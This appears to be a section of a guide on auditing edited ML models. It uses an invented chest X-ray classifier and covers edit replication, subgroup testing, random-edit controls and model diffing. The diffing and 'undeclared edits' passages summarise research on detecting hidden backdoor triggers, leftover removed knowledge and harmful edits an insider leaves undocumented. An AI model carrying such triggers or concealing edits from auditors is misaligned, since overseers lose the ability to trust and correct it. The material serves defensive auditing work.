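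Under the guidance, reviewers who check whether a model's design is sound should assess and document its main assumptions and qualitative judgements. If the design depends heavily on expert judgement, comparing predictions with real outcomes helps to show how good that judgement was. For example, two participants in the GAM Changer study raised the score of loan applicants with almost no debt. A bank that made this edit would probably lend to more of these applicants and could see how many repaid. If they defaulted more often than the edited model predicted, that would be evidence against the edit.

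The Federal Reserve describes documentation as a way to keep operations going and to track recommendations, responses and exceptions. But its section on documentation doesn't list what a record of a change should contain, and it doesn't mention failed attempts or edits to individual weights. A bank could follow that section and still keep only the final version of an edited curve.

The guidance recommends that models receive "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with enough expertise to understand the model, enough independence to be objective and enough influence to get it changed. An editor who confirms their own commits in GAM Changer doesn't provide this, but the second radiologist in the invented record might, if they can see the rejected attempts and have the authority to refuse the edit.

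## How an auditor can check an edited model

An auditor who has the edit record, the data and both versions of the weights can start by repeating the edit, which takes little computation, and leave the checks that need many retrained models until last. In the invented example, a radiologist switched off features 212 and 388 of a chest X-ray model, and developers then retrained its final layer.

### Repeating the edit

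The auditor loads the old weights, confirms their fingerprint, sets the two features' mask values to zero and retrains the final layer with the recorded seed. If the new fingerprints match those in the record, the record describes the released model. A mismatch may only be due to a difference between computers, so the auditor then compares the two models' weights and predictions. A difference of 0.0001 in the probabilities is harmless, but if 30 patients get a different diagnosis, something is probably missing from the record.

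An auditor can realistically repeat experiments on small models exactly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, reran three sets of experiments on two small language models and got identical result files, apart from the time stamps. The main set took about three minutes on an ordinary processor.

An auditor who repeats an edit with the same code will also repeat any mistake in that code. Huang examined existing code for switching off one attention head in GPT-2 small. The code acted after the model had mixed the heads' outputs, so it removed a little of every head. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with this code had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. An edit made with such code would still produce matching fingerprints. The auditor should therefore switch off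 one feature and confirm that its value becomes zero while the others stay the same.

### Testing on new data

The developers saw how three attempted edits performed on the 1,000 X-rays in the record, so the auditor should test the model on different X-rays. Some should come from the same hospital and some from elsewhere, such as emergency wards where few patients have drains yet. The auditor then splits the results by diagnosis and whether the patient has a drain, and also by age, sex and rare disease, because an overall average can hide damage in these groups.

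Small groups give imprecise results. For accuracy a on n X-rays, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

The edited model was correct for 79% of the 100 untreated patients, with a margin of error of 8 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be below the 75% minimum in the invented FDA plan. With 400 such patients, the margin would be 4 points.

An edit can also change a model without changing its accuracy. GPT-2 small got 99.5% on Huang's copying task and 0% on an arithmetic task, so no edit could lower its arithmetic score. An edit could also make the model much less confident at copying without changing its answers. An auditor should therefore compare probabilities too. If an edit lowers the predicted probability of a collapsed lung from 95% to 55% for a patient who has one, the prediction still counts as correct, but the model might miss the same condition on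 a slightly different X-ray.

### Reviewing the changed predictions

Error totals hide changes that cancel out, so the auditor lists every X-ray on which the two versions disagree. For the 1,000 X-rays in the record, the list might look like this:

| Group | Newly correct | Newly wrong | Change in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, drain | 27 | 1 | −26 |
| Collapsed, no drain | 24 | 3 | −21 |
| Collapsed, drain | 4 | 44 | +40 |
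| Healthy, no drain | 3 | 23 | +20 |
| Total | 58 | 71 | +13 |

The edit added only 13 errors overall but changed 129 predictions. A second radiologist should review the X-rays behind those 129 predictions without knowing which version of the model gave which answer. If many of the 23 new false alarms in the last group show skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung, the retraining has probably made the model too sensitive to faint lines.

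If an edit changes thousands of predictions, the radiologist can review a sample of them. If 5% of the changed predictions share a problem, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one that has it (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The auditor should sample each group separately so that the largest group doesn't make up most of the sample.

### Reversing edits singly and in groups

Next, the auditor undoes each edit alone and then in combination, repeating the retraining each time. Two edited features give four versions to compare. Twenty would give more than a million, so the auditor might undo each edit alone, then each of the 190 pairs, then larger groups of edits to features that respond to the same thing.

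Reversal can reveal backups that an auditor would miss by using removal alone. In the earlier example of drain detectors A and B, switching off either one alone lowered the score for "collapsed" by only 0.4. But once both are off, switching either one back on raises the score by 3.6, almost to its original value of 4. This shows the auditor that either detector could cause the false alarm by itself.

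When people have edited a model several times, an auditor with a complete record can remove one old edit by going back to the original model and repeating all the others. Subtracting the old change from the current weights isn't enough, because later retraining depended on it.

### Looking for what remains

A model can contain information about drains without relying on it. Fel and colleagues use this distinction to separate two kinds of goal. The invented edit only stops the final layer from using two features. Those features still respond to drains, so a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations, would detect drains as easily as before. To check whether the model relies on drains, the auditor could digitally remove them from some X-rays and see whether the diagnosis changes.

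If the edit was meant to remove information altogether, such as a patient's sex, the auditor should train a new probe to check for it, since the information may have moved to a direction that the old probe doesn't measure. New linear probes recovered the unwanted concept in most of Fel and colleagues' settings.

Linear probes can also miss some information. Suppose X-rays with a drain produce the activations (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and those without one produce (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No weighted sum of the two numbers separates the groups, but their product is 1 with a drain and −1 without. Fel and colleagues found that two methods of removing a concept, tested on the Waterbirds photographs, could leave information that only a probe using such products could detect.

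Probes can also give false alarms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that used the activations of a language model with random weights to partly predict whether film reviews were positive. The auditor should therefore run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

Networks can quickly relearn a removed concept, so the last step is to retrain a copy of the edited model for one or two epochs on ordinary hospital records. If the false alarm rate for healthy patients with drains climbs from 13% back towards 39%, the hospital will need to repeat this check after every update.

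### The random-edit control

An edit could pass all these checks even if switching off any two features and retraining would have worked just as well. To find out, the auditor compares it with random edits:

1. Choose one measure in advance, such as worst-group accuracy on new X-rays.
2. Draw 99 random edits of the same size and kind as the expert's.
3. Retrain after each one exactly as after the expert's edit.
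4. Count how many do at least as well as the expert's.
5. Calculate the p-value, the chance of ranking this high if the expert's choice were no better than a random one.

With B random edits, of which k do at least as well, the formula is

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

If 2 of the 99 random edits do at least as well as the expert's, the p-value is (2 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the expert had chosen no better than chance, the expert's edit would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would finish in the top three 3% of the time. Adding 1 to each number counts the expert's own edit. Without it, an auditor who found no random edit as good would report a p-value of zero after only 99 tries.

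The number of random edits limits how small p can get. With 99 random edits, p can't fall below 1/100. If the auditor tests ten edits, the correction for repeated attempts described earlier requires p ≤ 0.005 for each, which takes at least 199 random edits per test.

Comparing the expert's edit with a typical random edit shows how much the expert's choice of features helped, which the p-value doesn't measure. In the invented example, the expert's edit raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 79%. If the typical random edit reached 62%, about 4 of those 21 points would come from retraining and removing any two features, and the other 17 from the expert's choice.

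### Making the random edits comparable

A careless control can make almost any expert look good, so the random edits should match the expert's in several ways:

- **Layer.** Units in some layers matter more than others. Huang chose the five heads that mattered most on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Removing them lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 draws of either kind did as much damage, so p was about 0.001.
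- **Size.** Two features that are almost always zero make a weak comparison for two strong ones. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes adding random features until their removal takes away about as much activation as removing the chosen ones.
- **Activity.** The random features should be active on the same inputs. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) used controls with similar activation at the same places in the text. Features tied to a single word still mattered more than the controls, even among the least active quarter.

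If the expert chose from a shortlist, as in the SHIFT experiment, the random edits should come from it too.

The auditor should also allow the random edits as many attempts as the expert had. If each random edit has a 3% chance of matching the expert's result, the best of ten has a 26% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰). If the expert tried ten edits and kept the best, a result that 3% of single random edits would match is therefore weak evidence of skill. The auditor should draw 99 batches of ten random edits, keep the best in each batch by the expert's own criterion, and compare those 99 winners with the expert's edit on new data. This takes 990 retraining runs, which is practical for a final layer but not for a large network.

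An edit can outperform random edits and still affect more than its target. Huang also tested whether the five heads, compared with random heads, mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The p-value was 0.078, and it rose to 0.274 in a larger test. The auditor could similarly check whether the drain edit changes predictions more for patients with drains than for other patients.

### Tracing a fault to a stage of development

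A fault in an edited model may come from the original training, later training on a hospital's data, the edit or the retraining after it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, describe a method, first posted in June 2025, for estimating how the model would behave if one stage had never happened. The estimate for one case is

effect ≈ Σ gᵢEᵢ

where Eᵢ is how much of the final value of weight i comes from that stage, after allowing for later training, and gᵢ is how quickly the model's score changes with that weight. If a stage raised a weight by 0.5, later training reduced that contribution to 0.4, and the score rises by 2 for each unit of the weight, the stage added 0.8 to the score.

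Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates of each training stage's effect by retraining models with that stage left out. The correlations between estimated and real effects were 0.93, 0.98 and 0.74 in a three-stage test with chest X-rays, and 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for a hair-colour classifier. The possible error grows with the size of a stage's changes and the amount of training after it, so recent edits should be easier to assess than early training.

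The method needs a detailed log of the weights and training settings, which few buyers will have. For the invented edit, the auditor doesn't need an estimate, because retraining a final layer without the mask is quick. If the extra false alarms among healthy patients without drains still appear, the retraining caused them, not the removal of the two features.

### Comparing a model before and after a change

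Auditors can also compare two versions of a model without knowing what to look for, which researchers call model diffing. If the edit is a mask on two final-layer features, subtracting one version's masks and weights from the other's shows everything that changed. A difference spread over millions of weights is much harder to understand.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) look for the few directions in which a weight change most affects a language model's activations, then flag inputs whose activations lie unusually far along one of them. In nine tests on models with hidden triggers, this method flagged 93% to 100% of inputs containing the trigger and under 1% of ordinary inputs. It also flagged 36% to 95% of questions about topics that developers had tried to remove from three other models. The researchers could sometimes recover the removed knowledge, so the weight difference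 revealed both what developers had tried to remove and that some of it remained.

An auditor can learn about an edit from a model's activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models given further training for a narrow purpose. An AI agent that received an analysis of the activation differences identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. But the trace mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary text, so the method may reveal little about broader retraining.

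An auditor can train a sparse autoencoder on both versions of the model to find features that differ between them. Barez and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell whether such a feature comes from the change itself. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) gave more weight to directions that differed between the versions and found features responsible for the new behaviour across ten test models. Their method did better than other autoencoder methods but only matched simpler methods.

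Some differences between readings are noise. Wilam (*Calibrated concept profiles*, 2026) measures this noise by reading the same model twice with newly drawn prompts, and counts a change between versions as real only if it's larger than the difference between those two readings.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested weight, activation and output comparisons on the same models. The best method ranked a word describing the hidden change among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings, but no method was reliable against every kind of change. They also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. Some apparent detections also appeared in the controls, so they reflected the training data rather than the hidden behaviour.

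### Finding edits that nobody declared

An insider could deliberately make a harmful edit and leave it out of the record. If the auditor has a trusted fingerprint of the last approved version, any change to the files will cause a mismatch. Other methods matter most when no trusted copy exists.

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, tried to identify and undo single changes of fact using only the edited model. To identify a change, they trained the model on hundreds of known edits to name the new answer from the edited weights. To undo one, they removed the strongest directions from those weights, where the new fact tends to dominate. The table shows results for the ROME editing method, with the first column covering kinds of fact that weren't used in training:

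| Model | New answer identified | Original answer restored | New answer still given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 99.7% | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 94.4% | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

In the remaining cases, the model gave some third answer. These tests also assumed that someone had edited the model. Youssef and colleagues tried to tell edited weights from unedited ones by removing different numbers of directions and counting the distinct outputs. For Llama 3, the average was 1.84 with edited weights and 1.36 with unedited ones. These averages don't show how often an auditor would wrongly accuse a developer. *Position* (2025) notes that earlier detectors also needed a list of facts to check and examples to train on, and did poorly on some kinds of edit.

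A model may contain useful edits as well as harmful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited 100 facts in each of several models, then tried to undo only some of the edits without the original weights. In one test on Llama 3, undoing one edit at a time restored the original model's next word in 69% of cases and left 93% of the other edits unchanged. Undoing 50 at once restored 74% and left 80% of the others unchanged. Simply editing the 50 facts back restored the same share but left 91% of the others unchanged. In their hardest tests, fewer than half of the answers came out as intended.

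All these methods look for new facts or behaviour written into language models. An expert's mask only removes something, and none of these results show how often an auditor could find an undeclared mask without an earlier copy of the model.

### What an auditor can miss

Every check on outputs depends on the inputs someone chose. If the test set contains no children, a list of changed predictions can't show that the model has become worse at diagnosing them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of standard language-model tests in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*. They found that using a language model to describe differences between two models' answers worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders. These descriptions could help an auditor notice unexpected changes, but only on the prompts both models received.

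Access also limits what an auditor can do. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a comparison that needs only the probabilities two language models give to possible next words, but most other checks need the weights:

| Check | With the record, data and both sets of weights | With probabilities from both versions | With answers from the new version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the edit | Yes | No | No |
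| Test on new data and groups | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without probabilities |
| List changed predictions | Yes | Yes | Only if someone saved the old answers |
| Reverse edits | Yes | No | No |
| Probe activations and retrain | Yes | No | No |
| Random-edit control | Yes | No | No |
| Compare the two versions | Weights, activations and outputs | Outputs only | No |

A manufacturer that won't hand over its weights could still run the missing checks on its own computers under the auditor's supervision. The auditor should choose the random edits and supply the test X-rays, and the manufacturer should see neither until it has finalized the model.
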